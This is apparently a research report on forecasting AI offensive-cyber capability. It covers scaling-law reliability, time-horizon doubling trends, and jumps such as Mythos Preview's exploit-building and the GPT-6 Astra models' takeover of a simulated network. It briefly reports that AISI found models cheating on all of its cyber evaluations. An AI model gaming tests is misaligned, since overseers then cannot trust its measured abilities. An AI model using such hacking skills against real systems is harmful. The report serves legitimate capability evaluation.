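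Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 0.02 in a smaller model to 0.04 in a larger one, while the probability of one wrong answer rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The larger model is more likely to produce the right answer, but it now gets the question wrong. A forecaster has to predict both probabilities to predict the score. This particular problem shouldn't affect capture-the-flag tasks, which have no list of wrong options.

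*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly. The trends also depended on details of the set-up. On a common-sense test, scores rose and fell in one research project and followed a clean curve in another, although both trained models on some of the same text.

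The 39 percent figure probably underestimates the share of tasks a forecaster could predict. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if it closely fitted one simple kind of curve, so tasks with S-shaped curves didn't count. In one case, the trend was missing only because the models were too similar to each other. The result is still a serious warning about extrapolating from results on a single test, since researchers use most of these tasks all the time.

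### Identical models with different results

Some of the unpredictability comes from chance in training. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition with 200 seeds at each size. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't, with few in between.

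As the models got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful training runs rose more gradually. This matters because developers usually train only one model of each size. Suppose 30 percent of runs succeed at one size and 60 percent at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 42 percent chance of seeing the ability appear suddenly, and a 12 percent chance of seeing it disappear at the larger size.

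Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. They replaced parts of its last layers with random values, trained it further on news text mixed with exam questions, and repeated this 80 times. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the mix, some copies scored near zero because they couldn't follow the multiple-choice format, while others scored at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The researchers still found two groups when they measured the loss on the exam, so the scoring rule did not cause the split. A version three times as large learned the format every time.

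Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when an ability appears during training, using Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds at each size. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply, at a different point in each run. Larger models made this jump earlier on average, and all the models with 160 million parameters or more succeeded at the task by the end of training.

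Baherwani and colleagues also found that each jump probably came from the model learning a specific pattern of attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier tokens affect the next prediction. When they copied the attention patterns from just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it, the earlier model gained most of the ability. They could identify these patterns only because they already had a model that had learned them, so the method doesn't yet give forecasters any warning.

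These experiments used small models and simple tasks, because training a frontier model 200 times would be far too expensive. For hacking, much of the randomness between training runs may average out, since an attack draws on many skills and a large model learns most of them reliably. But if one step of an attack needs a skill the model is only just large enough to learn, two runs with the same data and compute could produce models that perform very differently on the same cyber range.

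### Whether reinforcement learning follows a curve

Most of these experiments concern pre-training, while recent hacking models have also gone through a lot of reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) looking for a scaling law for this second stage. They found that the share of problems a model solves, *R*, follows an S-shaped curve:

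*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M* / *C*)^*B*)

Here *R*₀ is the share at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *M* is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* determines how steep the curve is.

The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training a model with 8 billion parameters closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, 16,000 GPU-hours were enough to predict the results up to 45,000. The forecasts therefore extended to two to three times the GPU-hours used for fitting. The results were measured on held-out mathematics problems from the same collection as the training problems.

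A forecast made too early would be much less reliable. When *C* is far below *M*, the gain is roughly (*A* − *R*₀) × (*C*/*M*)^*B*, so a low ceiling that the model will soon reach can produce the same early results as a distant high one. The ceiling also depends on the training method. A change to the numerical precision of the model's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent, and some methods that looked better early on had lower ceilings. An outsider who doesn't know a developer's method therefore can't use another developer's curve to forecast its results.

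Individual skills may not follow such smooth curves. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that models with 4 and 14 billion parameters had almost no success for long periods, then improved abruptly. The tasks were programming puzzles and simulations of bouncing balls. Only programs that passed every check counted as successes, so the metric may have hidden some gradual progress.

But there is also a good reason to expect real jumps in this kind of training. In the method Khatri and colleagues started from, the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and training favours the attempts that did better than the group's average. If all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. Only 0.16 percent of groups contain a success when the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, compared with 81 percent when it succeeds once in ten. A model can therefore be stuck for a long time and then improve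 quickly, because each success makes further successes more likely. Across many problems, these jumps would happen at different times, so the average could still rise smoothly. A developer might then predict the average score on a thousand security puzzles quite well and still be surprised by when the model learns to solve a particular one.

Predicting how training on one subject affects another is even harder. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other subjects one improved while the other got worse. The researchers also fitted curves to the early part of training and found that the curves' accuracy depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

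One of their results suggests that testers could spot an ability early by giving a model many attempts at each problem, which can reveal solutions that a single attempt would usually miss. On a puzzle called BoxNet, the Qwen model succeeded in only 3.8 percent of single attempts before the extra training, but it solved 34 percent of the puzzles at least once when it had 1,024 attempts at each. After the mathematics training, it succeeded in 9.9 percent of single attempts. Testers should use both measures, though, because the extra training often raised the score on single attempts while lowering the number of problems the model could solve in 1,024 attempts.

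### From short tasks to attacks that last hours

None of these experiments used security tasks. The programming tests are the closest in subject, and only Ruan and colleagues forecast agents' scores. Ho and colleagues came closest to matching the length of a real attack. Their ability score accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so scores on ordinary tests help indicate how long a task a model can complete. But their extension of the trend to October 2028 predicted a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 percent range of 2.6 to 30 weeks, and a defender would prepare very differently for the two ends of that range.

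Long attacks also magnify small errors in a forecast. Suppose a developer correctly predicts from short tasks that its next model will succeed at each step of an attack between 97 and 99 percent of the time, which is an excellent forecast by the standards of these studies. The model would then complete an attack with 32 equally hard steps between 38 and 72 percent of the time, and one with 100 steps between 5 and 37 percent of the time. The success rate measured on short tasks also may not hold in a long attack.

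These methods could still help predict hacking ability if developers applied them to each step of an attack separately. A developer could give its smaller models thousands of attempts at each step, fine-tune them on the steps they never complete, and record a forecast before it trains the large model. If the smaller models still never completed a step, the developer would know that its forecast had a gap there. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

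## Trends in cyber test results over time

Scaling experiments relate ability to computing power, but outsiders rarely know how much a developer has used. People who test hacking ability therefore usually plot their results against release dates. AISI, Epoch AI and Lyptus Research (a small Australian group) have published trends of this kind. All three found rapid growth, and in each case the newest models scored above the fitted trend.

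### How testers build a time horizon

AISI and Lyptus borrowed their method from METR, which developed it for software tasks and describes it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that 30 minutes and two hours average to one hour. If it has no reliable timings for a task, it uses an expert's estimate. METR thinks its figures are probably too long, because its contractors know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. Leaving out failed attempts makes the figures shorter, because the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to give up.

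METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to human time. One way to write the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human expert needs, *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, and *k* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1 and *h* is two hours, the model succeeds at 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 10 percent of 18-hour tasks. The same model therefore has an 80 percent horizon of only 30 minutes, while a criminal who needs just one success in ten could use it for work that takes an expert two days. If *k* is about the same for every model, the horizons for 50 and 80 percent success double at the same rate. In November 2025 AISI did get the same doubling time for both.

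A model can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others, even when all of them are about as long as its 50 percent horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of METR's tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. A model with a two-hour horizon for hacking may likewise succeed every time at some two-hour attacks and never at others.

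The last step is to draw a curve through the models that were the best available when they came out:

horizon after *m* months = starting horizon × 2^(*m*/*d*)

where *d* is the doubling time. METR compared this exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It decided against an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of growth slowing down, and the early part of an S-curve gives almost no information about where it will level off.

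All of this assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found this broadly true, but with a kink in the relationship between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 5 to 20 minutes may therefore not represent the same amount of progress as increasing it from one hour to four, although both are two doublings.

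### AISI's estimates

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. It gives a doubling time of roughly eight months "as an estimated upper bound", so AISI already thought growth might be faster.

By February 2026 AISI's estimate was 4.7 months. AISI called the change an acceleration, but the two estimates cover different periods. The December estimate starts in early 2023, while the February one starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Part of the difference may come from leaving out the slower early years. AISI also based the December figures entirely on experts' guesses of how long tasks take, and it now has measured times for some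 tasks.

When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which is good evidence that no single unusual result produced the faster pace. But each of these fits used the same tasks, token budget and type of curve, so the true uncertainty is wider than this range.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trend lines. AISI could not measure by how much, because Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. These tasks take an expert eight to 12 hours, though AISI timed very few people on them. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

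Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of that length, but six are too few to establish even an 80 percent success rate. A model that could solve 61 percent of such tasks would still solve all six in a random set about 5 percent of the time (0.61⁶), so the perfect score is compatible with a true rate from about 60 to 100 percent.

Some of the successes may also be the result of cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR uses automatic searches and human reviewers to look for cheating, and corrects the scores it finds to be wrong. If newer models cheat more often and testers miss some of it, the measured trend will be steeper than the real one.

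### Lyptus Research and METR

The Lyptus study grew out of a smaller project by Lyptus's founder, Peters. In *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five existing sets of cyber tasks that take humans from half a second to 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50 percent horizon of six minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every five months. Peters (2025) later listed the project's limitations, including its single-shot tests, in *extending cyber task horizons*. Peters recounts in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering* that the follow-up work led to the founding of Lyptus as a not-for-profit.

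The new study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the doubling time as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a 50 percent horizon of just over three hours. They were above both of Lyptus's trend lines, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a summary of Jack Clark's newsletter about the study. Both models came out in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview, so it was not the first model to beat a trend line for hacking.

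Doubling times from different studies are easier to compare than the horizons themselves. If Peters's six-minute horizon had kept doubling every five months, it would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026. Lyptus measured a horizon ten times as long. Differences in the tasks and in how the studies tested the models may explain much of the gap. But their doubling times are close, at 5 and 5.7 months. One reason is that some errors change the horizons without changing the doubling time. If every human time in a study is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, but the horizons still grow at the same rate.

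METR's software results are a useful comparison because METR has measured them for longer. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that when METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from about 165 days to about 131. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed. A new set of tasks can therefore change the estimate of the recent doubling time by about a fifth. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data for models since late 2024, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included.

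| Tasks | Tester | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | AISI | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | 8 months |
| Cyber | AISI | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months |
| Cyber | Lyptus Research | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Cyber | Lyptus Research | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| Mainly software | METR | Since 2019 | 6.5 months |
| Mainly software | METR | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |

The recent estimates are fairly similar, even though three different organisations chose the tasks. The estimates are not fully independent, because METR's tasks include some on cybersecurity. But their similarity makes it unlikely that the rapid growth in hacking ability is just a result of which puzzles AISI chose.

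Growth was also faster in the recent period in every case. This change was not specific to hacking. Epoch AI's general index of AI ability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. A forecaster who followed the usually sensible practice of using the longest available record would have underestimated growth. Over two years, the horizon becomes about 5 times as long with a doubling time of 9.8 months, and about 19 times as long with one of 5.7 months.

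### Epoch AI's combined index

Calculating a time horizon requires knowing how long each task takes humans, and most published hacking tests lack that data. Epoch AI instead combined the scores from its fifteen or so tests into one index, much as Ho and colleagues did for general tests. With this index, two models can be compared even if they haven't taken all the same tests.

From early 2025, the best scores on the cyber index rose roughly in a straight line. Epoch AI measured a model's lead as how many months later the line would reach that model's score. Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Neither interval includes zero, so both models were probably ahead of the trend, but the size of Mythos Preview's lead is very uncertain. If the length of tasks models can complete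 doubles every 4.7 months, a 7-month lead means tasks 2.8 times as long, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.8 times.

Epoch AI had to decide what counts as a perfect score on some tests. ExploitGym tests whether models can build exploits for 898 real vulnerabilities, but its makers estimated that only 60 to 70 percent of them allow the required kind of exploit. Epoch AI therefore treated 65 percent as a perfect score, and found that any figure from 50 percent up gave much the same result. Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from big jumps on four tests or groups of tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges, and a test on smart contracts, which are programs that control digital money.

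The index also shows how a saturated test can hide a difference between models. Many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, and some commentators concluded that the two were about equally good. Epoch AI found a clear gap once it included newer and harder tests. Some of the confusion arose because several testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5.

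### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation shows how far Mythos Preview was above AISI's trend. It is only illustrative, because it starts from a single model. AISI put the 80 percent horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in late September 2025, at 16 minutes. Mythos Preview arrived in early April 2026, about 6.3 months later. The two doubling times give

16 × 2^(6.3/8) ≈ 28 minutes

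16 × 2^(6.3/4.7) ≈ 40 minutes

Even with a doubling time of 4.1 months, the shortest AISI found by leaving out a model, the projection is only 46 minutes. Yet Mythos Preview solved every task that takes an expert eight hours or more. Eight hours is 12 times the 40 minutes projected by the faster trend line, which would put the model about 17 months ahead of that line.

That figure is misleading, though, because it compares two different measures. The 40 minutes is the task length at which a curve fitted to the whole set of tasks predicts that a model will succeed 80 percent of the time. The eight hours comes from a perfect score on six tasks. A fairer comparison is with AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from a few months later, which puts the 80 percent horizon of the best models at roughly two hours under the same limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI doesn't say which model this refers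 to, but Mythos Preview was among the newest it had tested on these tasks. A model can solve all six of the longest tasks and still have a two-hour horizon if it fails some of the shorter ones, because the curve is fitted to those failures too.

The fitted horizon of two hours is three times the 40 minutes on the faster trend line, which puts the best models about seven months ahead of that trend. This matches Epoch AI's estimate, although the two are not independent because Epoch AI's index includes AISI's puzzles and ranges. A factor of about three in the twelvefold gap is therefore probably real progress beyond the trend. The other factor of four is the difference between the fitted horizon and eight hours, and AISI's test cannot show how much of it is real. The six long tasks may happen to suit the model, or the model may be far better than its fitted horizon suggests.

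The projections' starting point, Sonnet 4.5, is another source of error. AISI used the model to explain how to read its results, and it may have been somewhat below the trend line when it came out. If so, both projections are too low and the real lead was smaller than seven months.

### How the token budget changes the trend

AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task matters more than it used to. In work with the security company Irregular, AISI noted that until recently a larger token budget rarely changed the results, because many models soon got stuck.

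AISI has since found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a human would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's puzzles only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some of these took up to 50 million.

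At 50 million tokens, the 80 percent horizon of the best models was about 14 hours instead of two. That is longer than any task in the set AISI described in May, so the figure depends on extending the curve beyond the data. When Lyptus raised the budget from two million to ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50 percent horizon also rose, from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

Larger token budgets raise the trend and also make it steeper, because newer models gain more from them. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A 60 percent steeper trend would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months, so the horizon would become 17 times as long in a year instead of 6 times. The choice of token budget therefore affects the estimated pace far more than leaving out any single model does.

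McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at large budgets indicate what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at small budgets indicate what people with less money could achieve. Neither budget is therefore the only correct one to use. A horizon measured with a small budget can also rise because a new model needs fewer tokens, even if its predecessor could solve all the same tasks with more. That efficiency still helps an attacker who pays by the token.

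### What a trend can show once tests are saturated

METR has run into the same problem with its software tasks, and warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, that interval spans about 15 months of progress. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities METR tracks are increasingly hard to measure.

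New tests don't stay difficult for long either. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Kovacs reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) that AISI's hardest cyber range was also saturated by December 2026.

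Saturation makes it especially hard to tell whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. After a one-off jump, later models would be further ahead than the old trend predicted, but the doubling time would still be 4.7 months, whereas a faster trend would have a shorter doubling time. For example, if the best model in April had a horizon of two hours, the best model eight months later would have a horizon of about 6.5 hours with a doubling time of 4.7 months, or about 13.5 hours with one of 2.9 months. AISI could hardly distinguish between the two using its set of tasks, and by late November it had listed no newer doubling time among its posts.

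There was also some warning of the 2026 results. The newest models Lyptus tested had beaten its trend lines before Mythos Preview came out, so a careful forecaster had reason to expect faster progress than the lines predicted.

The direction of change has been easy to predict. The best models could do longer or harder tasks over time in every one of these studies, even though AISI, Lyptus and Epoch AI used different tests. The pace has been much less stable, and small differences in the doubling time greatly change when models reach a given level. If models start from a two-hour horizon, they could do a 40-hour week of expert work after about 35 months with a doubling time of 8 months, after 20 months with one of 4.7, and after 13 months with one of 2.9.

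## Large jumps between successive models

Two results from 2026 look most like sudden gains. In April, Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits where earlier models had almost always failed, and it became the first model to take over AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved a harder network, Zero Energy, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. OpenAI released Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra about two months later, in September.

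The number of attacks that models complete can jump suddenly even if successive models have been getting gradually further through each attack. To tell whether that happened here, we need to know the previous model's score and how far it got before it failed.

### Mythos Preview and exploit-building

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, largely because of the model's skill at building exploits. No public test at the time was hard enough to measure that skill. Two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared over the following weeks. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic researchers, reports the model's scores on both. Anthropic has a stake in these results, but academic researchers led the work on both tests, and the ExploitBench team checked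 the results and transcripts from that test.

ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities, all since fixed, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The test leaves on V8's sandbox, an internal barrier meant to stop a flaw in one area of memory from giving an attacker control of the rest. Every model tested could trigger the flaws. Only Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and later models made any progress towards an exploit inside the barrier. Mythos Preview was the only one that could reliably get past it, and it took full control in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model took full control under the same conditions, although one did in two cases with private tools.

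Those zeros show that the earlier models really were close to zero at the last stage. They are much better evidence than a zero on a cyber range because each model had three tries at each vulnerability in two versions of the test, or 246 tries in all. A model with a 2 percent chance of success on each try would have less than a 1 percent chance of failing all 246, assuming the tries were independent. On a range tested ten times, the same model would have about an 82 percent chance of failing every try.

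A tester following the 16-stage scores would have had some warning, because Opus 4.6 began to make progress in February, two months before Mythos Preview. But all of that progress was in the stages before the barrier, and the tester could not have told from the scores when a model would get past it. This is the best evidence for a sudden gain, because the jump remains even when testers give credit for partial progress.

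ExploitGym is broader, with 898 vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux operating system and other widely used programs. Cheng and colleagues gave each model two hours per task. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 tasks and Mythos Preview on 157, a tenfold increase. These figures count only exploits that used the intended vulnerability. When exploits that used other flaws are included, the totals are 36 and 226, an increase of about sixfold. The time limit may also have widened the gap, because a slower model could run out of time on tasks it would eventually have completed.

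A common objection to exploit tests is that they remove the defences a real attacker would face. It applies to these ExploitGym results, since the researchers switched off the standard protections. It applies less to ExploitBench, where a real defence stopped the other models. Cheng and colleagues say that February's best models could barely build exploits even in simulations with most defences disabled, and that ExploitBench shows the same pattern as Anthropic's earlier work on the Firefox browser.

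Another possible problem is that the vulnerabilities are old, so a model may have read about them in training. OpenAI later reported a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, gives a score of 39 percent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, but familiarity could explain part of the difference. Familiarity is less likely to explain Mythos Preview's lead, because other models had presumably read much of the same public material and still scored zero. In one case Mythos Preview carried out a plan that one of the test's makers and another expert had discussed privately and rejected as too complicated.

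Anthropic's test on smart contracts avoids the problem by using 12 contracts that real attackers exploited after January 1st, 2026, when the training data of every model tested had already ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about 75 percent more than the next best model. Its lead on ExploitBench was much larger. The two tests measure different skills, though, and the dollar total depends heavily on whether a model can exploit the few contracts that hold the most money.

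The ExploitGym scores also make it possible to compare the April jump with what came after it. If about 584 of the tasks are possible, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, Opus 4.6 solved 2.6 percent of them and Mythos Preview 27 percent. Noze puts GPT-6 Astra at 42.4 percent of all the tasks, which would be about 65 percent of the possible ones. Because scores flatten near the maximum, it is fairer to compare the odds, meaning the number of successes for each failure:

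Opus 4.6: 15 / 569 ≈ 0.03

Mythos Preview: 157 / 427 ≈ 0.37

GPT-6 Astra: 381 / 203 ≈ 1.9

The odds rose about 14-fold in the two months to April and then about fivefold in the five months to September. If OpenAI's set-up was similar to Anthropic's, progress was unusually fast between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and continued afterwards. This agrees with Epoch AI's finding that Mythos Preview was months ahead of the trend.

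### Mythos Preview in simulated networks

On AISI's ranges, the same model looks much less like a break with the past. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs and Opus 4.6 in none of its 10, which is weak evidence by itself that the models differ. If they had been equally good, Mythos Preview would have got all three finishes by chance about one time in ten. The step counts are more informative, and they show a large improvement over Opus 4.6, which already got halfway through the attack.

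Soon afterwards, GPT-5.5, from a different company, also finished 3 of 10 runs. The doubling from 3 to 6 finishes between checkpoints of Mythos Preview could be luck, since two equally good models would show a difference at least that large in the later version's favour almost one time in five. AISI concluded that its estimate of what the best models can do may change meaningfully with a later version of the same model. If so, part of an apparent jump between two releases may be smaller gains between versions that outsiders never see.

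Scores on AISI's expert-level puzzles also rose steeply, with some models scoring in between. No model could complete any of the puzzles before April 2025. *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos*, from gentic news, reports that a year later Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.6 percent, GPT-5.4 52.4 percent, Mythos Preview 68.6 percent and GPT-5.5 71.4 percent. Mythos Preview clearly outscored the first two, but by far less than a factor of ten.

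Cooling Tower, the range built around industrial equipment, is harder to interpret. The first version of Mythos Preview could not finish it, while the later one finished in 3 of 10 runs, when no other model had done so. Epoch AI had to leave this result out of its index because AISI had not published the average number of steps the later version completed. The number of finishes doesn't show whether that version improved throughout the attack or only needed to get past the office-computing sections that had stopped the earlier one.

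### Whether Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding vulnerabilities as well as exploiting them. Several reports appear to support this. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities than its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as an elite security researcher, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year of its usual testing in under three weeks.

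But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models through Project Glasswing, which meant that many more people were looking for flaws, with much more computing power. An older model with the same budget might have produced a similar spike. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. If that holds generally, many defenders running cheap models in parallel could find many of the vulnerabilities that an expensive model finds.

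AISLE's claim doesn't settle the matter, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding one. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 functions contains a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw but also raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the harmless functions would leave its user about 500 false alarms to check. A model that recognises the flaw just as reliably but raises false alarms on only 0.1 percent of the harmless functions would leave about ten, yet both models would pass a test of whether they could recognise the flaw.

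The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provided a more direct test by having Mythos Preview check their code. It reported one real vulnerability, of low severity, and four false ones. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found flaws better than earlier tools had. Curl is among the most heavily audited software, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI takes this to mean that earlier AI systems were already very good at finding flaws.

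That is plausible, but curl is a poor test for comparing models, because if only one or two flaws remained in its code, even a far better model could not have found more. The result counts against the claim that Mythos Preview finds serious flaws in any code it searches, but it can't show how the model compares with its predecessors on code that has been searched less thoroughly.

Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a clear leap in building exploits, but is unsure how much better it is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. The model's main advantages in finding flaws are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. A model that can build an exploit can prove that a suspected flaw is real, so a jump in exploit-building could make searching much cheaper for defenders and attackers, even if the model notices no more flaws than before. Measuring any jump in finding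 flaws would require running Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on the same unfamiliar code with the same budget.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, which AISI built with the security company SpecterOps, simulates the network of a fictional company that does secret commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate sections, for corporate work, management and research, with protections that include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that monitors individual computers for attacks. AISI gave each model a machine connected to the network but no login details. The model's only objective was to take administrative control of the research section.

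GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault ended its twelfth. With so few runs, the true success rates could be as low as about 78 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 76 percent for GPT-6 Astra, so completion rates don't distinguish the two models. But the newer model was almost three times as fast. Constantin reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, which made the headlines, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

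Besides the disabled safeguards, AISI gives several caveats about these results. No people or AI systems were responding to the attacks. AISI had also disabled a Windows feature that protects login details, because it did not work well in the simulation. The network is small and has no cloud services or real users. A misconfigured router let the models pass off their connections as coming from inside the network, which gave them an easier start than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI treats this as equivalent to starting with a foothold. The next version of the range will test starts from outside and inside the network separately.

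These caveats mostly limit how far the result applies to real companies. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The caveats explain less of the difference between the models, because Sol also ran without safeguards and against the same range. The router mistake may be an exception. If the Astra models found the shortcut and Sol didn't, that alone could account for much of the gap.

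The accounts by Zorz, Thesis9 and Constantin give no measure of how far Sol got on Zero Energy before it failed. Without something like the step counts from The Last Ones, readers can't tell whether Sol nearly succeeded each time or never got started. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol could already do

Irregular tested both Sol and GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, and its results help to show how far apart they are. FrontierCyber, its newest test, asks a model to break into current software and devices in which nobody has planted a flaw. CyScenarioBench consists of long attacks with many stages, and the Atomic Challenges test single skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

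| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, attacks on networks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra does much better than Sol on most of these tests, but Sol was near zero only on the elite tasks, where neither model solved any. Across all of FrontierCyber, the number of tasks solved rose from 34 to 86 out of 226. Irregular assigns the difficulty levels partly by prediction, and Sol did about equally well on the first three, so the labels are only a rough guide. The test also changes over time, so only results from the same version are comparable. Irregular's earlier report, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive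 Security Benchmarks*, has Sol solving 19 of 197 tasks.

The scores for avoiding detection hardly changed. Zero Energy didn't require this skill, because nobody was watching the network. The two models might therefore have differed much less, or not at all, on a range with active defenders.

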